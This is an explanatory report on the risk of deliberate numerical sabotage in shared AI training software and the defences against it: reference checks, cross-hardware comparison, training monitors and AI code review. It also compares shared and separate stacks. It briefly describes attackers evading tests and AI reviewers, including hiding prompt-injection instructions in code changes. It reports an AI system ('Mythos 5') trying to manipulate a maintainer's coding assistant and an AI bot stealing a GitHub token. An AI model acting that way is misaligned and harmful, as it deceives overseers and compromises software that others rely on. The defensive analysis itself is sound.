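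Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an XLA bug that stayed hidden for about eight months. It affected finished models running on TPUs, not training. Anthropic's software chose Claude's next word from the most probable candidates, which it found with a fast approximate routine. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the top candidate sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the XLA bug, a separate fault that sometimes made the approximate routine return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

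The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Two other faults were affecting Claude at the same time, which made user complaints harder to interpret. Anthropic reversed the change for the Haiku 3.5 model about ten days after deploying it, and for Opus 3 eight days later.

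A bug in training can be even harder to notice. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined a Megatron-LM bug that selected the wrong word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) when the library split a model across GPUs. The faulty run's loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from a correct run's loss. Developers of a new model usually have no correct run to compare with. Wan et al. (2025) also found that many failures in large-scale training, including runs that hang, slow down or drift from their expected course, produce no clear error.

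Deliberate bugs could be much harder to find than these. An accidental bug often breaks something that people notice, and its author normally helps to fix it. An attacker can make the bug appear only under conditions that the tests don't cover, keep the error within the tests' tolerance, and explain away early reports, as Jia Tan did with a misleading fix for xz.

An attacker's change has to achieve something as well as get past reviewers, and most small numerical errors would only make a model slightly worse. The known accidental bugs don't indicate how many remain undetected.

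### Checking code before a run

Nobody seems to have measured how often expert reviewers catch deliberately harmful numerical changes. The 116 compiler bugs show that review misses some errors, but not what fraction it misses, and PyTorch's reviewers are already short of time. A direct measurement would be fairly easy to design. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, planted silent bugs in working programs and recorded which testing tools detected them. Researchers could plant similar bugs in pull requests and record which ones reviewers catch, if the project agreed and nobody merged the altered code.

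A reviewer can compare a kernel's output with that of a slow, simple version that uses 64-bit arithmetic, rather than rely on reading the code. The simple version has almost no rounding error, so nearly all of any difference comes from the kernel. The reviewer still has to decide how large a difference is normal.

TTrace estimates how much difference rounding alone could cause. It runs a small version of the model on one device, then runs it again after changing the inputs by about as much as rounding would. The gap between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors at each layer, and TTrace uses it to set a limit. If the version split across many GPUs differs from the single-device version by more than that limit, TTrace reports a possible bug. It then feeds identical inputs to each part of the two versions to find where the error began. Each run takes one training step,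 and adding TTrace to Megatron-LM takes fewer than ten lines of code. It detected 11 known bugs in the library and three new ones.

TTrace's developers designed it to find mistakes in how a program divides its work, not tampered kernels. If the one-device version uses the same kernels as the version that divides its work, a harmful kernel could give the same wrong answer in both. The developers couldn't switch everything to 32-bit arithmetic because some widely used kernels, such as FlashAttention, require low-precision numbers. An attacker could also make a kernel behave correctly whenever the model is small.

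Random tests are unlikely to catch a fault that is rarely triggered. If a kernel fails on one input in a million, 100 random tests would have about a 0.01% chance of exposing the fault, and it would take about three million tests to have a 95% chance. But a training run that used the kernel a billion times would trigger the fault about a thousand times.

Real training data can therefore be a better test than random numbers. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that chips which pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data. ByteDance's SDCHunter system finds faulty GPUs by replaying the exact work that triggered a failure, and it has dealt with 40 incidents. This can reveal a broken chip, but two Nvidia GPUs running the same altered library will still produce matching results.

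Comparing results from an Nvidia GPU and a TPU is a stronger check because most of the software below the model differs too. To escape detection, an attacker would have to alter two compilers or sets of kernels in the same way. Few developers can make this comparison cheaply, though Anthropic already uses both kinds of chip. Anyone can check a single operation against the same one on an ordinary processor, where Anthropic's faulty routine gave correct results. But ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat a large training run, so engineers first need to know which operation to suspect.

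Formal equivalence checking would avoid sampling by proving that two programs give the same result for every input. TTrace's developers considered this and judged it impractical. They would have had to turn a whole distributed program, including custom GPU kernels, into equations, and software for solving such equations handles exponentials and other non-linear functions poorly. The equations would also have treated every number as exact, so the two sums at 256 would be provably equal even though bfloat16 gives different answers. Proofs are more practical for narrow questions, such as those that TileLang's compiler gives to Z3.

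### Monitoring the run

Most developers monitor a training run through broad measures such as the loss. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) describe these signals as coarse, noisy and of little help with many training errors. Both authors work on TrainCheck, a tool that looks inside the training program.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which records training programs known to work and automatically infers rules that a healthy program should obey, such as that copies of the same weight on different chips stay equal. It then checks new runs for violations.

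TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while the older methods in the comparison detected three. According to *torchtest2*, most of the 20 came from distributed training, compilers and frameworks, so they are a relevant test for a shared training stack. *Training with Confidence* reports that TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

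TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause of 10 errors and came close for the other eight. Its false positive rate was below 2% across 63 training programs. The University of Michigan (2025), where the researchers work, says the false alarms followed recognisable patterns and were fairly easy to dismiss. But an attacker could try to make a real alarm look like one of these false ones.

All 20 errors were accidents, so TrainCheck would probably detect fewer than 90% of deliberate attacks. If the programs it learned from already used an altered library, it could learn the altered behavior as normal. A compromised package might also disable TrainCheck, and Gao and colleagues warn of the same risk for other checks that run inside the same program. A developer could check the records on a separate machine, but a compromised program could still send false records.

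### AI review of code changes

AI review has no measured detection rate for harmful numerical changes either. The closest evidence concerns AI-written tests. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, which gives a language model the patterns they had found in known compiler bugs and has it modify existing tests to provoke similar bugs. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs in recent versions of PyTorch's compiler. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. This is a good result for code that experts had already reviewed, but it doesn't show how many bugs AlignGuard missed.

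| Defence | Measured results | False alarms | Main cost | How an attacker might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | — | — | Reviewers' time | Make the change look like an optimisation |
| Reference implementation | TTrace: 11 known and 3 new bugs | — | One training step per run, plus setup | Alter a kernel that both versions use |
| Comparison across hardware | SDCHunter: 40 incidents with faulty chips | — | Repeating part of a run | Alter software that both chips use |
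| Formal equivalence checking | — | — | Too high for a whole training program | Hide the error in rounding |
| Training monitor | TrainCheck: 18 of 20 accidental errors | Below 2% | Recording healthy runs | Disable the monitor or corrupt its examples |
| AI review and AI-written tests | AlignGuard: 23 new bugs | — | — | Rehearse against the same model |

False alarms are a particular problem for AI review because nearly every change is harmless. Suppose one of PyTorch's roughly 17,000 commits a year was harmful, and an AI reviewer caught 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones (both percentages are invented). Maintainers would get about 170 false alarms a year, or one every two days, and at most one real alarm. They could investigate that many, but after a hundred false alarms they might not look very carefully at the next one.

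An attacker can also practise against a commercial AI model by rewriting a harmful change until the model stops objecting, which is much harder to do with a particular human reviewer. The attacker could hide instructions to the AI in the change, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to manipulate a maintainer's coding assistant. PyTorch could make practising less useful by using several models and keeping its prompts private.

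AI reviewers would be more useful if they had to support their objections with tests. If a model flags a kernel, it can write a test that compares the kernel with a simple 64-bit version on the flagged inputs. A maintainer can then run the test and see the wrong number without having to trust the model. No such test can support a model's approval when it finds nothing wrong, so that approval should not replace a human reviewer's.

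## Is one shared stack safer or riskier than several?

Reviewers will probably miss some harmful changes, so it matters how far a missed change can spread. If every frontier developer trained on PyTorch, one bad release could reach all of them. If each wrote its own stack, an attacker would have to compromise each stack separately to reach them all, but each would have fewer people maintaining it.

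### The case for sharing

Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for sharing in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," Raymond wrote, meaning that with enough users and programmers, almost every problem will look easy to somebody. Each user uses a program differently and brings different skills, so every new user raises the chance that someone can find a given bug.

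PyTorch has far more users than any private stack could have, so a student with an unusual GPU may run into a bug months before a frontier developer would. Sharing a stack also spreads the cost of maintaining it. PyTorch's automated testing alone costs more than $1.5 million a month. When the maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who upgrades gets the fix.

Scarce expertise is another argument for a single stack. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by staff with less expertise. Very few people can write or review GPU kernels, so the argument is probably even stronger there than for office computers.

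### The case for several stacks

In a software monoculture, many organisations rely on the same software, so one flaw affects them all. The classic warning, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), is about Microsoft Windows. It distinguishes random faults from attacks. If a computer breaks down by chance, an identical spare can take over. But if an attacker finds a flaw in the computer, the spare has the same flaw, so only a different kind of system helps.

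Attackers also have more reason to work on a popular target. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Gartenberg, a critic of the 2003 report, who said that any popular operating system attracts attackers. He meant this as an objection, since a popular replacement for Windows would attract them too. But it also implies that attackers would work harder on a stack used by five frontier developers than on one used by a single developer.

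Geer and colleagues worried mainly about worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next. A compromised PyTorch release doesn't spread that way, because each developer has to install it. The researchers also thought that the greater danger was among ordinary users, and that society could protect a unique, valuable target by concentrating trained people around it. PyTorch's release system is such a target, so their reasoning supports guarding it heavily as well as avoiding dependence on it.

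### A model with five developers

Suppose that five developers share one stack, and that each year it has a 1% chance of a compromise that reaches them all. Alternatively, each has its own stack, with fewer reviewers and a 3% yearly chance of compromise, independent of the others. These figures are invented. With separate stacks,

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - 0.03)^5 \approx 14\%$$

$$P(\text{all five}) = 0.03^5 \approx \frac{1}{41{,}000{,}000}$$

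Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, used the first formula to show how quickly small risks add up. In a company with 5,000 computers, at least one infection becomes more likely than not once each computer has a 1 in 7,200 chance of being infected. By the same formula, each private stack would need a yearly risk of about 0.2%, a fifth of the shared stack's, to bring the chance that anyone is hit down to 1%.

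If harm is proportional to the number of developers compromised, the shared stack is better, because it averages 0.05 compromised developers a year and the separate stacks average 0.15. Separate stacks are better only if a compromise of all five developers at once is more than 15 times as bad as a compromise of one.

One shared stack is probably no riskier than several for theft of weights. Someone who wants a frontier model needs to steal only one of the five companies' models, and the other four add less. Concern about theft is therefore a reason to share a stack. If sabotage is the main concern, separate stacks are better, because a hidden fault in all five companies' models would leave no unaffected frontier model to check them against or to use instead.

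However, individual companies have little reason to choose the separate design. Sharing cuts each developer's own risk from 3% to 1%, even if the public would care most about avoiding a compromise of all five. Geer and colleagues thought governments might have to correct market failures of this kind.

Real developers also have choices between these extremes. One is a private fork of a shared project. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) describes a similar proposal for deliberate "strains" of popular products, only some of which would be vulnerable to any given worm. Another is to install updates at different times. The table applies some more invented figures:

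- **Staggered upgrades.** The developers install each release 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after it comes out, and a bad release has an even chance of discovery in every two-month period.
- **Private forks.** Each fork has a 50% chance of having replaced the compromised code, but also has a 0.5% yearly risk of its own.
- **Two stacks.** Three developers use one and two use the other, and each stack has a 2% yearly risk.
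- **A common component.** All five separate stacks also need the same driver, which has a 0.5% yearly risk.

| Design | Yearly risk to one developer | At least one hit | All five hit | Average number hit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared stack | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Shared, with staggered upgrades | 0.06% to 1% | 1% | 0.06% | 0.02 |
| Shared, with private forks | 1% | 3.4% | 0.03% | 0.05 |
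| Two stacks | 2% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.10 |
| Five stacks | 3% | 14% | 1 in 41 million | 0.15 |
| Five stacks with a common component | 3.5% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.17 |

Staggering upgrades cuts the chance of a compromise at all five developers by a factor of about 16, without making a compromise at any one of them more likely. If even the fastest developer waited two months, the chance of a compromise at at least one of the five would also halve, because PyTorch's other users would have had time to find the problem. These benefits depend on quick discovery. If a subtle numerical change had only a 50% chance of being discovered in any ten-year period, all five developers would still install it in 0.95% of years.

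Private forks shift risk around instead of reducing it. Each developer's risk stays at about 1%, but the compromises rarely happen together.

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later wrote that in monoculture terms "two is little better than one". In the model, however, two independent stacks cut the chance of losing all five developers from 1% to 0.04%. Schneier was thinking of a single organisation's network, where an attacker may need to break into only one system. The same concern applies to a developer that runs both PyTorch and JAX. If hostile code in either can steal its keys, and each has a 2% risk, the developer's total risk is about 4%.

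The driver in the last row carries only a small risk, but it makes a compromise of all five about 200,000 times as likely as it would be with fully separate stacks. The benefit of using several stacks therefore depends heavily on how separate they are.

### Do more users mean more reviewers?

Heartbleed is the usual counterexample to Raymond's argument. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's websites used for encryption. A missing length check let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and keys. The flaw was in public code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. The project had only one full-time developer.

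Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. A feature added in 2013 let an attacker make a program fetch and run code from elsewhere by getting it to log a certain kind of text. Researchers disclosed the problem about eight years later, in December 2021. A fix for shared code is available to everyone at once, but each user still has to install it. The Log4j team released a fix quickly, but many companies didn't know they had the library because another package had brought it in.

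These cases only partly refute Raymond's argument. Most of his examples are bugs that users run into, but nobody ran into Heartbleed by using a website normally, and nobody would run into a backdoor that stays inactive until its author triggers it. Having many users protects well against ordinary faults but only weakly against faults that appear only when someone looks for them. The xz backdoor was an exception because it happened to slow down logins.

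*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* covers the code repositories of 52 open language models, more than three quarters of which use PyTorch. Half of the vulnerabilities in the packages they depended on went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, or nearly five years, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. The longer delay doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful, because searching old code more thoroughly also uncovers older flaws, which raises the average delay.

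Fixes also reached users unevenly. Of the repositories that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, 75.8% included at least one vulnerable version. When maintainers updated a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe release, but only 17.3% of the projects had merged a pull request about a vulnerability. Many of these repositories accompany research papers and may have had no active maintainer, so a frontier developer with a security team should do better.

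Both the benefits and the dangers of sharing are concentrated in a few packages. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in the packages around PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found it among 13,486 packages related to language models. About 99.3% of those packages had fewer than five direct dependents, while the five most used accounted for 37.3% of all downstream chains.

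Hu and colleagues then traced 180 known vulnerabilities through this network. At the second level of dependence, a vulnerability affected a median of 5 packages but an average of 142, because those in a few very popular packages affected many more. These figures probably overstate the practical danger, since a program can depend on a package without ever running the faulty part. Also, most of the packages were for building applications, and fewer than 8% were for training. Even so, the result suggests that a limited security budget would protect more people if it went to a thorough review of one very popular package rather than a quick look at a hundred obscure ones.

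### Do separate programs fail separately?

The model's figure of 1 in 41 million assumes that separate stacks fail independently. Engineers once hoped to use this independence to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, the majority is still right if only one version makes a given mistake.

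*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. Each version was very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

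Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result covers only one small program, as they acknowledged, and it concerns accidental errors, not deliberate attacks. An attacker who puts a backdoor into PyTorch doesn't automatically get one into JAX, but can try the same method on both, and projects with similar build systems may have similar weaknesses.

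A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each of the five stacks has a 1% risk, and that every tenth year is a bad one in which each has a 21% risk, perhaps because attackers have a new way into GitHub accounts. The average risk is still 3%. But the chance of a compromise at all five is now

$$0.9 \times 0.01^5 + 0.1 \times 0.21^5 \approx 0.00004$$

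or about 1 in 24,000, which is roughly 1,700 times the earlier figure. It is still far below the shared stack's 1%, so diversity continues to help, though much less than the simple model promises.

Nobody could measure such a small probability directly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software for systems such as aircraft must have an extremely low failure rate, no practical experiment can show that separate versions fail independently. They also found the other arguments for assuming independence too weak. A developer should be equally skeptical of any claim that the joint risk is tiny.

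### Are PyTorch and JAX separate enough?

PyTorch and JAX have different code, maintainers and stewards, so they offer more diversity than two forks of one project would. How much underlying software they share depends on the chip. On Nvidia GPUs, both need Nvidia's driver, and JAX's compiler, XLA, also uses cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL. A harmful change to NCCL could damage training in either framework. OpenXLA also keeps its own fork of Triton. Both projects host their code on GitHub and publish packages on PyPI.

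On TPUs, PyTorch and JAX are moving closer together. In December 2025, Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* reported that Google's own engineers used JAX with XLA, while most outside developers used PyTorch, which Nvidia had spent years tuning for its chips. Google and Meta have since built TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs run on TPUs with few changes. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) announced the open-source release on 20 October.

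When TorchTPU compiles a PyTorch model, PyTorch's TorchDynamo records the model's operations as usual. TorchTPU then translates them into StableHLO, the format that OpenXLA's compilers read, and passes them to Google's XLA compiler instead of TorchInductor (Basile, Ko and colleagues, *TorchTPU*, 2026). Developers can also add custom kernels written in JAX or Pallas. A PyTorch run on TPUs therefore uses the same compiler as a JAX run, and may use some of the same kernels. An older adapter, PyTorch/XLA, already used XLA, but PyTorch plans to replace it with TorchTPU, which has much more support from both companies.

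Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports training results on up to 8,192 TPUs. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, and a run on Qwen 3 8B used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical capacity. That model has about 8 billion weights, 1/200 as many as DeepSeek's largest V4 model. The results make frontier training with PyTorch on TPUs look feasible, but they don't show that anyone has done it. Meta does use TorchTPU in production. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta uses it to serve models, with software that previously needed JAX to run on TPUs.

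Amazon has similarly launched a tool, TorchNeuron, that runs PyTorch code on its Trainium chips after one configuration change, according to Reuters' *Amazon launches TorchNeuron to challenge Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026). ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* reports that Amazon is also contributing changes to PyTorch to remove code that ties it to particular chips.

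Frameworks are therefore converging while chips become more varied. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a presentation to PyTorch developers, called PyTorch "the natural unifying layer" for mixed hardware. If that is right, a compromised Nvidia compiler would reach fewer training runs than it would today, and a compromised PyTorch release would reach more. There is no sign yet that Google will move Gemini off JAX, and xAI's plan for a stack in C would work against this convergence. But a new developer that wants to use TPUs now has less reason to learn JAX.

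One security benefit of this convergence is that engineers could more easily check for altered kernels by comparing the same training steps on different chips. Amazon says its engineers ran the same training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, and the model learned the same things at the same rate. This test would not reveal a change in PyTorch's own Python code, because that code would be the same in every run.

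### Has AI bug-finding helped defenders or attackers more?

AI has already found faults in shared training software. The 23 bugs AlignGuard found in PyTorch's compiler illustrate Raymond's argument, since one research team's work can benefit every PyTorch user. AI has also helped attackers. In February 2026 an AI bot stole a GitHub token, and that theft began the chain of attacks that reached LiteLLM. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws each side found with AI this year, and a fair count would be difficult because attackers don't publish theirs.

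Finding bugs may also no longer be the slowest step in fixing them. Raymond quotes Torvalds as saying that finding a problem is a bigger challenge than understanding it. If AI makes bugs easy to find, maintainers still have to confirm each report, write a fix and review it, and PyTorch's reviewers were already overloaded in May. An attacker with the same list needs only one exploitable flaw and no one's approval to use it.

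Delayed upgrades make this worse. A developer that upgrades six months after each release could stay vulnerable for about eight months after PyTorch's maintainers publish a fix in their repository, while anyone can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix. Staggering upgrades, which did so well in the model, therefore leaves developers open to known flaws unless they immediately add urgent security fixes to their old version.

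Private stacks have a different advantage, because attackers can't scan code they haven't seen. Frontier developers also have some of the best AI models and could use them to make up for having fewer human reviewers. If this halved each private stack's risk in the model, from 3% to 1.5%, the chance that at least one developer was hit would fall from 14% to about 7%. The shared stack would still do better on that measure, even if AI didn't improve it.

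AI could also make extra stacks much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program, where *N* versions used to cost nearly *N* times as much as one. But if the same model writes or reviews all the versions, the same errors could appear in all of them. A developer that wants an independent second version should use at least a different model to write it, and preferably people who haven't read the first.
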